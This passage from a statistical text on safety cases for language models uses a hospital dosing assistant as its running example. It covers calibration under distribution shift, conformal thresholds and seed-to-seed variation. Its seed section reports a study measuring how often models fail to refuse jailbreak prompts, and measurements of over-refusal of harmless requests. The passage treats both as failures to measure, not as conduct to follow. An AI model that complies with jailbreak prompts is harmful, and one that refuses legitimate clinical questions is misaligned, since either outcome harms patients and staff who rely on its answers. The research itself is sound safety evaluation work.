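### Measurements on language models

Researchers studied this problem in image and text classifiers before they studied it in chatbots. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. Later papers cite it as evidence that a model calibrated on one distribution is rarely calibrated on another.

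The most detailed recent measurements compare calibration across languages. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 language models that developers had fine-tuned to return a probability for each option of a question. They used the same questions in English and 13 other languages, so difficulty of content did not vary. Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8.

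For each model, Du and colleagues found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of accepted English answers were right. At the same threshold, 92.6% were right in the other languages on average, and 90.0% in Tamil, where the error rate was therefore twice the intended 5%. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7.

A developer who machine-translates an English test may underestimate how much less accurate the model is in another language. On a reading comprehension test, accuracy in Tamil was 15.3 points below English when people translated the questions, but only 6.2 points below when a language model did.

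Other studies mostly agree. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) finds higher calibration error in languages with little training text than in those with plenty. In one comparison, the error was 27 points versus 17. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 18% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in Mandarin, compared with 11% in English. But *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that translating questions into Marathi changed GPT-5.4's calibration only slightly. Newer models may handle translation better, or the translated questions may have been unusually easy for a model to follow, like Du and colleagues' machine translations.

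A change of subject can make confidence scores as unreliable as a change of language can. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a small classifier to predict from a 2-billion-parameter model's activations whether its answers were right. On new questions from the datasets used in training, 95% of the answers that scored at least 0.5 were right. On six new datasets, 88% were. Even with a threshold chosen in hindsight, keeping 95% of the accepted answers right meant accepting 21% of all answers instead of 62%. The underlying model also answered fewer questions correctly on the new datasets, 65% compared with 81% on the original ones, and Alves and Vermeersch could not separate that effect from the change in the scores.

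*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a more extreme failure, in a classifier that judges whether a video model has seen enough of a clip to answer a question. Its ECE was 0.10 to 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, 14% of its judgements were right with the old threshold and 87% with one chosen for the new data.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, trained confidence estimators on ten sets of questions and tested them on six others, including medical, legal and financial ones. The best-calibrated estimator had an average ECE of 0.148, and the one that ranked answers best had an AUROC of only 0.672. These figures show how well the estimators worked on new sets of questions, but not how much the change of questions worsened their performance.

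Confidence scores sometimes remain useful for ranking answers when deployment differs from the test. In *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), models became less accurate as questions became more specialised, from general exams to medical entrance exams, but their confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as before. A pharmacist could still use these scores to decide which answers to check first, but the error rate among answers above a fixed confidence threshold could rise.

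Agents carry out tasks in many steps, and their calibration can change within a single task. Kaddour and colleagues asked for a probability of success at several points during each programming task. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% three quarters of the way through. It succeeded on 27% of the tasks. Its estimates fell about as much on tasks it completed as on those it failed, so the drop was little help in predicting which tasks would fail. A correction fitted to the early estimates would have lowered the late ones, which were already too low.

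Training can improve an agent's estimates in a familiar setting. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter agent for predicting whether its attempts at simulated tasks would succeed, and its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. By contrast, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three methods that used only prompting, and the agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate with all three.

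Calibration can also change from day to day. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tracked three models that predict online clicks. After one training period, all three predicted too few clicks for the first two days and too many by the fourth. Calibration error did not grow steadily with time since training, though the researchers had expected it to. This is a reason not to judge a calibration test by its age alone, although the models studied were not language models.

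### Reweighting the test answers

Under covariate shift, a developer can estimate the new error rate from the old test by giving more weight to the kinds of question that will become more common:

$$\text{error rate in deployment} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{answer to } x \text{ is wrong}]\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For the dosing assistant, each answer about an adult gets a weight of $0.80/0.975 = 0.82$ and each answer about a child a weight of $0.20/0.025 = 8$. All 12 errors were in answers about adults, so the estimated error rate is $12 \times 0.82/1200 = 0.82\%$, lower than the original 1%.

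The estimate fell because the answers about children, which were all correct, now carry more weight. The upper bound more than doubled because that extra weight rests on only 30 answers. One wrong answer about a child would have added 0.67 percentage points to the estimate. By a standard measure of effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the 1,200 weighted answers are equivalent to about 530 unweighted ones.

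Reweighting assumes that $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods for estimating performance without new labels make this assumption. The test must also include every kind of question that will come up in deployment. If deployment includes questions about premature babies and the test has none, reweighting can't correct for the gap.

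The developer knew the weights here because it had defined two groups. For free text, developers usually train a classifier to distinguish test questions from deployment questions and convert its probabilities into weights. Afrin and Shihab tried this on language models that judge other models' answers and state a probability that each answer is correct. They fitted a correction to the judges' probabilities in one of eight domains, such as mathematics or summarisation, and applied it in another.

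In a simulated covariate shift with plenty of overlap, weighting reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as low as with perfect weights. Between real domains, the score was 0.362 with or without weighting. The classifier could tell the two domains' questions apart almost perfectly, so there was hardly any overlap. A correction designed for label shift helped on simulated label shift, but between real domains it made the probabilities worse in 49% of cases. With only 40 questions per domain, the individual comparisons are noisy, but the averages suggest that neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the differences between real domains well.

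### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use marked examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate. One of them, conformal risk control, can decide when a model should answer and when it should abstain. For each threshold, it counts how many of $n$ marked questions the model would have answered wrongly, adds one for the question still to come, and requires

$$\frac{\text{errors} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha,$$

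where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. Even with no errors, this needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ marked questions, or 49 for a limit of 2%. The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the new question could have come from anywhere in the marked set without making any statistical difference. It also counts errors among all questions, while the hospital's limit applies to released answers.

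Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) set an abstention threshold on one set of questions and tested it on another. When the threshold came from easier questions, two of the three models made several times as many errors on harder ones as the target allowed. When it came from harder questions, the models abstained more than they needed to on easier ones. The third model was about equally accurate on both sets and stayed close to the target.

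Some methods try to adapt the threshold to the new mix. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group each input belongs to, and proves that the guarantee still holds if the classifier meets a strict calibration condition. The developer would have to defend the calibration of this second model too. In the paper's test on detecting language-model hallucinations, both the standard and adaptive methods came close to the target on average, but the adaptive method varied less between mixes.

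A guarantee that holds on average can also hide weak protection for a particular group. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) cites evidence that one conformal threshold for pooled data can give some groups much less protection than others. It also cites a study of security decisions in which a fixed rule passed a test against an error budget but exceeded that budget on new inputs.

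### Predicting accuracy from unmarked answers

Once the assistant is in use, the developer will have thousands of deployment answers that nobody has marked. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose estimating accuracy from the model's confidence in such answers. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), takes three steps:

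1. Choose a score for how sure the model is, such as its highest probability.
2. On the marked test answers, find the threshold at which the share of answers below it equals the share that are wrong.
3. On the unmarked deployment answers, count the share below the same threshold. This is the estimated error rate.

In the dosing test, 300 of the 2,000 answers were wrong, so ATC would set its threshold just above the 300 lowest scores. If 22% of next month's answers fell below that threshold, ATC would estimate an error rate of 22%. This estimate is accurate as long as the number of right answers below the threshold still equals the number of wrong answers above it.

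Developers can legitimately use model confidence this way to reduce their uncertainty, because they first check the confidence against marked answers. Garg and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers, with a few text classifiers. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for ATC and for the simpler method of using mean confidence as the accuracy estimate. The researchers recalibrated each model on test data before using either method.

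| Data | Mean confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos, natural shift | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Photos of living things, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Photos of living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Photos of objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was the better method in all five cases, but it was least accurate on new subgroups, the case most like opening a children's ward. Even an error of 1.6 points would be too large for a safety case that has to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate.

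Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for every shift. Suppose two futures have the same deployment questions but different correct answers to some of them. The marked test data and the unmarked deployment data are the same in both futures, so any method must return the same estimate of a model's accuracy. But a model that gives the correct answers for the first future will make more errors in the second, so the estimate is wrong in at least one of them. To identify the accuracy of an arbitrary model, the developer needs assumptions that leave only one possible relation between questions and correct answers.

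Assuming either covariate shift or label shift would be enough to estimate a model's error rate in deployment. But Garg and colleagues show that the two assumptions can imply different error rates from the same data, and that no one can tell from the data which is true. Afrin and Shihab prove a similar result for calibration. If an answer could be right 25% of the time in one possible deployment and 75% in another, and nothing observable distinguishes the two, any confidence assigned to it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

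Suppose new guidance changes the correct dose for 10% of the hospital's questions, all of which the assistant used to answer correctly. Accuracy falls from 85% to 75%. The questions and the assistant's confidence are the same as before, so ATC still estimates 85%.

Later methods use unmarked data differently, but the proof still applies to them. Li and Kamnitsas (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrate confidence separately for each class, because models are often most overconfident where one class is much more common than another. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that earlier methods rely only on evidence from the model under test, whose predictions may be biased by the shift, and adds a second, more general model. This may help if the second model makes different mistakes.

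Language models can also be used to check one another. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) compares two estimators that infer each model's accuracy from a group's ungraded answers. Both ranked the models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97 between estimated and true accuracy. But both overestimated every model's accuracy, one by 14 points on average and the other by 10. A developer could use them to choose the best of several assistants, but not to show that the chosen one is safe.

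### Marking a small sample from deployment

The proofs about unmarked data no longer apply once someone marks answers from deployment. If pharmacists mark the answers using current guidance, the marks will reflect a changed dose as well as a changed mix of patients. Even a few marked answers can improve a model's probabilities. In *Pause and Reflect*, setting the threshold on 25 marked questions from the new dataset brought errors back under control in every case, although the models then answered fewer questions.

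Afrin and Shihab fitted a temperature to 16 marked answers from the new domain. This made the probabilities worse than leaving them uncorrected in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a more flexible correction fitted to the old domain. Much of that advantage came from using a simpler correction, since a temperature fitted to the old domain made the probabilities worse in only 13% of cases.

Du and colleagues chose new thresholds for each language, aiming for 95% accuracy, and came closer to that target with more marked answers. Accuracy on fresh questions was 93.7% with 50 marked answers, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. The new thresholds also meant accepting fewer answers, 73% on average and 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. At a hospital, pharmacists would have to check the answers that were no longer accepted.

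Recalibrating a judge's probabilities also requires choosing a new threshold for accepting answers. When Afrin and Shihab recalibrated their judges on other domains but kept the threshold at 0.5, the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the overall loss from the decisions rose.

A sample large enough to improve a threshold may be far too small to support a safety claim. If pharmacists mark 50 released answers about children and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for children is still 5.8%. But the sample would be very likely to expose a serious problem. If 10% of such answers were wrong, the pharmacists would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one.

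To support the 2% claim for the new mix, the developer needs at least 128 released answers about children if none is wrong, or 193 if one is. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would have only a 28% chance of getting 128 in a row right, so the developer should plan for more. With 500 answers about children and five errors, the 97.5% bound for children falls to 2.3% and the combined bound to 1.9%, just under the limit. The developer could instead mark a random sample of all released answers in deployment and compute a single bound, without having to estimate the share of children. Either way, the result applies to the period and wards that the sample covers, and the developer has to monitor whether later questions still fall within that scope.

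## Retraining with new seeds

If the developer retrains the dosing assistant, even with the same data and settings, the new version will have different weights and perhaps a different error rate on the same hospital questions. The 1.6% bound came from a test of one checkpoint, so the developer has to specify in the safety case whether the claim covers only that checkpoint or also the versions that replace it.

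### The checkpoint and the recipe

A training recipe is the data, architecture and procedure used to produce a checkpoint. It does not specify the seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Running one recipe with three seeds gives three checkpoints.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a single released checkpoint, the "artifact", from the "procedure" that produced it. Researchers had based many conclusions about BERT, a widely used language model from Google, on one checkpoint without knowing whether they held for the procedure. The team therefore trained 25 new versions with different seeds. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the new versions, but it beat all 25 on one task and did worse than all 25 on another. Small differences in the training setup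 may partly explain these two exceptions.

Let $L(s)$ be the failure rate of the checkpoint trained with seed $s$. A test of the deployed assistant estimates $L(s)$ for one seed. The recipe's average failure rate is $\mathbb{E}_s[L(s)]$, and the next version's failure rate will be a new draw, $L(s')$. A hospital that keeps using the same checkpoint needs to know only $L(s)$. If it plans to accept updates, it also needs to know how much $L(s')$ may differ from $L(s)$.

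### A study of 150 models

The most detailed evidence on safety training comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 open base models of a billion parameters each, which came from 25 pretraining recipes that used different text, with three seeds per recipe. They then gave each base model the same further training twice, including safety examples, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

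Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 prompts that it should have refused, and a separate model judged which responses were refusals. This gave each model a list of 3,212 rates of failing to refuse, and the researchers measured the correlation between each pair of lists. Because 20 responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, even the lists of two identical models would not correlate at exactly 1. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}$, where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how consistent each model's rates are between one half of its responses and the other.

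| Pair of models | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different post-training seeds | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| Same recipe, different pretraining seeds | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Different recipes | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

Two copies of one pretraining run had almost the same weak points. A new pretraining run changed them noticeably, and changing the recipe as well made little further difference. This order held in all 25 recipes. A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and related models also did badly on the prompts where one model failed most often. On the worst tenth of one model's prompts, a model from another run of the same recipe failed only about 7% less often.

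The differences matter more to a developer who keeps a list of known failures. When one model failed to refuse a prompt at least nine times in ten, a copy from the same pretraining run also did so in 75% of cases, and a model from another run of the same recipe did so in 61%. A list compiled on one checkpoint would be a useful starting point for testing its successor, but it would include some prompts that the successor handles well and omit some of its failures.

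Correlations compare which prompts a model fails on, not how often it fails overall. For the overall rate, the recipe explained 49% of the variance between models (95% interval 12% to 70%), the base model within its recipe 32% (16% to 59%), and the post-training seed 19% (11% to 37%). These intervals are wide, and the percentages also depend on how much the 25 recipes differ. A set of nearly identical recipes would explain less of the variance, even if the seeds had the same effect.

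A single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points, about as much as the recipes' averages differed from one another. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order from the averages of all six models per recipe. Using three base models per recipe reduces the typical error to 1.99 points.

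Reusing a seed does not necessarily reproduce the checkpoint. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed and initial weights, but the calculations on graphics processors still varied slightly. After safety training, models from these three runs correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds of the same recipe and 0.985 for copies of one run. In a safety case, a developer therefore cannot assume that a model retrained with the same recipe and seed has the same weak points. The old test applies to an exact copy of the tested weights, used with the same settings.

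The automatic judge estimated the average failure rate poorly, putting it at 52.8%, which an audit adjusted to 27.8%. It was better at measuring differences between runs. When the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models themselves, copies of one run again agreed more closely than separate runs did. The gap in correlation was 0.156 with the researchers' labels and 0.203 with the judge's, although the interval for the researchers' figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294.

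### Seeds in later training

A hospital is unlikely to pretrain its own model but may fine-tune a supplier's base model, in which case only the fine-tuning seed changes between versions. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on two sets of ordinary instructions from which safety-related questions had been removed. They used five seeds for each combination of model and instruction set, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled.

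Fine-tuning made the models more harmful with every setting and seed, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, a version of the smaller model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. All versions received the same 440 requests, so the choice of requests can't explain the gap.

Fraser and colleagues also tested the same checkpoint five times at a temperature of 0.7, and its score varied because it sampled its answers at random. If a developer retrains the assistant and tests each version once at that temperature, the differences in score will combine variation from retraining with variation from sampling. Testing at temperature 0 leaves only the variation from retraining, but the results describe the deployed assistant only if the hospital also runs it at temperature 0.

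Other measures vary less. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for three ways of training Qwen3-8B to refuse unsafe requests. Across up to 12 passes through the training data, the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests differed between seeds by at most 2.3 percentage points, but the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8 points. In a hospital, an assistant that refuses too many legitimate questions might also cause harm by delaying treatment. A developer who measured only unsafe responses would have overestimated how stable the training was.

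Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", and found a result similar to the one for refusals. They fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 11 billion parameters, on each other's instruction data with three seeds. The patterns of bias depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data, and varied slightly between seeds. Each pretrained model came from a single run on its own data, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the pretraining data from that of the particular run. The 150-model study could because it had three runs for each recipe.

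### Inputs that nobody tested

Retraining the assistant with new seeds can show the developer how much its behaviour on untested inputs varies under the same training procedure, although it doesn't change the checkpoint already on the wards. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on a standard test. These models may behave very differently on other inputs, and nothing in the procedure makes it more likely to return the one that the developer would want.

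In one example, the researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed for fine-tuning. The models' AUROCs varied more on a type of camera that was missing from the training data than on the standard test. There were only 287 photographs from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference in variation was still unlikely to be due to chance after accounting for sample size (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

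Children's doses could be the dosing assistant's equivalent of the new camera. Suppose three versions trained with different seeds make similar numbers of errors on questions about adults, but one gets 1% of children's doses wrong and another gets 9% wrong. The developer would then know that good results for adults don't determine the error rate for children. That is a reason to collect more test questions about children, but comparing the versions doesn't give the deployed checkpoint's error rate for them.

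Individual answers can also change while accuracy stays stable. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 tasks. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the versions averaged 85% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two versions disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average. So about one in six of a version's errors were on questions that a given other version got right. If the hospital's staff have learned which questions the assistant tends to get wrong, an update with the same accuracy could still make errors they don't expect.

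Predictions for rare words seem to be especially sensitive to the seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the token probabilities of small models from five pretraining runs. The runs ended up fairly close together on frequent tokens, but further apart on infrequent ones than they had been before training, when every model gave all tokens about the same probability. Names of uncommon drugs may well be among the infrequent tokens, though the researchers did not test them.

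### The spread from three runs

Developers can rarely afford many training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question benchmark, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

The researchers withdrew five conclusions they had drawn from single runs, about matters such as better training data, because every difference was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between seeds. They point out that the margin of error researchers usually quote, 3.4 points for a test of this size, covers only the choice of questions, not variation between training runs. They calculate that reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes would take about 11 seeds for each, and a 3.2-point difference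 would take about 40.

Three runs are also too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. If the scores follow a normal distribution, its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the variation could be anything from a nuisance to large enough to make any single score nearly meaningless. The study measured accuracy, not safety. Some other behaviour hardly changed between runs, and all three versions reasoned in Greek, for example. But the version with the low score also failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

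Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap combines the uncertainty from seeds and from test questions by extending the bootstrap to resample the trained versions as well as the questions. This works well with 25 versions, but with only three, it can never draw a version worse than the worst of those three. It also estimates the training recipe's average performance, whereas a hospital that installs an update uses one particular checkpoint.

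### The dosing assistant retrained

Suppose the developer trains the assistant three times with the same recipe but different seeds, and tests each version on fresh questions. The first version is the checkpoint the hospital already uses. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each version releases 1,200 answers.

| Version | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound for this version |
|---|---|---|---|
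| First | 12 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Second | 19 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Third | 31 | 2.6% | 3.5% |

Only the first version meets the 2% requirement. The average observed error rate is 1.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points. Random choice of questions would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.38 points. If all three versions had the same true error rate, their error counts would differ this much only about 1% of the time, so retraining probably changed the rate.

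The developer now wants to know how a fourth version might do. If the rates of versions from this recipe follow a normal distribution, the one-sided 95% prediction limit is

$$\bar r + t\, s \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}} = 1.72\% + 2.92 \times 0.80\% \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} = 4.4\%.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average rate, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of versions. The 1 under the square root allows for the fourth version's own variation, and the $1/n$ allows for error in the average. The multiplier $t$ is 2.92 instead of the usual 1.645 because three versions give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the developer repeatedly trained three versions, calculated the limit and then trained a fourth, the fourth version's observed rate would exceed the limit in 5% of cases.

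The same data support three different limits, depending on what the claim is about.

| Subject of the claim | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| The first checkpoint's error rate | 1.6% |
| The recipe's average error rate | 3.1% |
| A fourth version's observed error rate | 4.4% |

The developer has only three training runs, which limits what the data can show about the next one. Pooling the results gives 62 errors in 3,600 answers and, by the usual formula, an upper bound of 2.1%, but that formula assumes that one checkpoint gave all the answers.

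The first checkpoint's bound doesn't apply to its successor because the calculation uses only the answers of one fixed set of weights. Even if the fourth version has a true error rate of 3%, the first version's test would still have found 12 errors, and its bound would still be 1.6%. The 5% error probability accounts only for bad luck in the choice of questions, not in the choice of seed.

By the same reasoning, the poor results of the second and third versions don't raise the bound for the first, provided the developer had already chosen to deploy it. If the developer had trained all three and kept the best, it would need to allow for that choice. Dividing the 5% by three, as in the Bonferroni correction, raises the bound from 1.6% to about 1.8%, which still meets the requirement.

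The prediction helps with planning. To support the 2% claim, a version can make at most 15 errors in 1,200 released answers, and under the normal assumption a fourth version has about a one in three chance of staying within that limit. The developer should therefore expect to train several candidates for the next update and set aside enough questions and pharmacists' time to test each one.

More runs would lower the limit, but not enough to remove the need for those tests. If ten versions had the same average and standard deviation, the limit would fall from 4.4% to 3.3%. Even with unlimited runs, it would be about 3.0%, because versions trained with this recipe differ from one another. To get the limit below 2%, the developer would have to improve the recipe or make its results more consistent.

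### When the normal assumption fails

Training runs sometimes split into two groups, those that learn a skill and those that don't. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer, and continued training it on news text mixed with exam questions. They did this 80 times. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, some of the resulting models scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. The others scored at least 25%, the rate for random guessing. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so accuracy scoring alone had not created them.

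A model three times as large learned the format every time from the same mix of data. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar jumps in small models, with ten seeds per size. The jumps happened when a model learned the attention patterns that a task needs. Larger models may therefore be more consistent on any given skill but may still split into two groups on harder ones. The Greek scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 also look more like an occasional failure than even variation around an average, though three runs are too few to tell.

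The prediction limit would be unreliable if training runs fell into two groups, one with far more errors than the other. Suppose three versions of the assistant made 9, 12 and 15 errors. The formula would give a limit of 1.8%, which seems to meet the hospital's requirement. But if one run in ten produced a version that made 60 errors, three runs would still have a 73% chance of producing none of those versions, and the developer could not tell from the three results that they were possible.

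### What the seeds leave fixed

Most of these studies used small models. The 150 models had a billion parameters each. The largest model in the fine-tuning studies had 36 billion, of which it used about 4 billion for any one token. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters each. Each model took about 15,000 hours of processor time, which explains why few people repeat such runs.

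It is unclear how far the results carry over to the largest current models. Fehlauer and colleagues found that bigger models became more alike late in training, but their largest had only 410 million parameters. In the 150-model study's follow-up at smaller sizes, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, but three sizes of one recipe are too few to show a trend.

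Changing the seed also leaves most of the training recipe unchanged. All three versions of the dosing assistant learned from the same documents, so if those documents contain an outdated dose, every version may repeat it, and then the spread between versions won't show the error. The training length stays fixed too, although *Safety for Whom?* found that longer training could reduce unnecessary refusals while making models comply with harmful requests more often.

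A real update usually changes part of the training recipe on purpose. The developer might add new dosing guidance, or the supplier might replace the base model. The 4.4% limit covers only another run of the old recipe, so it doesn't apply to such an update, which might be better or worse than all three versions. The spread between seeds is still useful for comparing error counts before and after the update. If the updated assistant makes 20 errors where the old one made 12, the developer shouldn't conclude that the new guidance caused the increase, because retraining without new guidance produced differences just as large. Whatever the cause, 20 errors in 1,200 released answers are too many to support the 2% claim for that checkpoint.

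## Using ensembles and weight posteriors as stand-ins for developer uncertainty

The developer had pharmacists mark answers from three versions of the dosing assistant, and they found 12, 19 and 31 errors. Comparing the versions' answers with one another would have been much cheaper. If all three recommended 250 mg, the developer might conclude that little remains unknown about that question, whereas a split between 250 mg and 500 mg would need investigating. Several methods quantify this kind of disagreement, and their usual justification comes from Bayesian statistics.

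Training data never single out one setting of a network's weights. A weight posterior is a probability distribution over the possible settings, given the data and a prior. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is a setting of the weights and $D$ is the training data. If the posterior is spread over weights that lead to different doses, the data have not settled the dose.

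The developer knows which weights the hospital uses. The posterior describes uncertainty about which weights best match the process that produced the training data, but the safety case concerns how often the hospital's weights lead to a wrong dose.

### Three ways to get a spread of models

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a network with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it with a limited number of models.

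A deep ensemble consists of several models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Its prediction is the average of its members' predictions. An ensemble of five requires five full training runs, and answering a question takes five times the computation of a single model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes less compute because it freezes a pretrained model and trains only small corrections to some of its weight matrices. The original layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and the adapted layer multiplies it by $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, training a correction of rank 8 means adjusting 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A LoRA ensemble contains several of these corrections, trained with different seeds on top of the same $W$.

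The Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It treats the trained weights, $\hat\theta$, as the peak of the posterior, measures how steeply the posterior falls away from that peak, and fits a normal distribution with the same peak and curvature:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\bigl(\hat\theta,\ \Lambda^{-1}\bigr).$$

Here $\Lambda$ contains the second derivatives of the negative log posterior at $\hat\theta$. For a single weight with a trained value of 2 and $\Lambda = 25$, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$, so about 95% of draws fall between 1.6 and 2.4. Each draw of all the weights gives another model. For a whole network, $\Lambda$ is far too large to store, so developers simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer.

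### Splitting the entropy of the average

Suppose $M$ models give the distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ over possible answers, with average $\bar p$. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$H[\bar p] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m] + J.$$

The first part is the mean entropy of the members. The second, $J$, is their disagreement, which is zero only if all members give the same distribution. In Bayesian terms, $J$ is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, or how much we would expect to learn about the answer from knowing the right weights. Researchers often call it BALD, for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement". They usually label $J$ epistemic uncertainty and the mean member entropy aleatoric uncertainty.

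The table shows two cases for a question where the only options are 250 mg and 500 mg.

| Probability of 250 mg from each of two members | Entropy of the average | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

In the first case, each member is fairly sure but they favour different doses, so more than half of the entropy comes from disagreement. In the second, the disagreement is zero whichever dose is correct. If the correct dose is 500 mg, both members are badly wrong, and the little uncertainty they show would usually be labelled as chance.

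Disagreement reveals a minimum error rate. Suppose two versions of the assistant give different doses for 3% of questions. If each question has one correct dose, at least one version is wrong on each of those questions, so their average error rate is at least 1.5%. A safety case needs a maximum error rate, which disagreement can't provide because both versions may give the same wrong dose on any number of the other questions.

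### Visible and invisible error

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of language models' error shows up as disagreement. They used the pretraining loss, the negative log-probability of the next token. Some of this loss, $E$, is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable. If $\bar L$ is the members' average loss and $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of their pooled prediction, then

$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}) + (L_{\text{ens}} - E).$$

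The left side is the average member's reducible loss. The first term on the right, the spread, is the loss that pooling removes, and it is visible as differences between members. The second term is the loss that remains after pooling, which those differences don't reveal. It includes loss from whatever the architecture is too small to represent and from any other mistakes that all members share.

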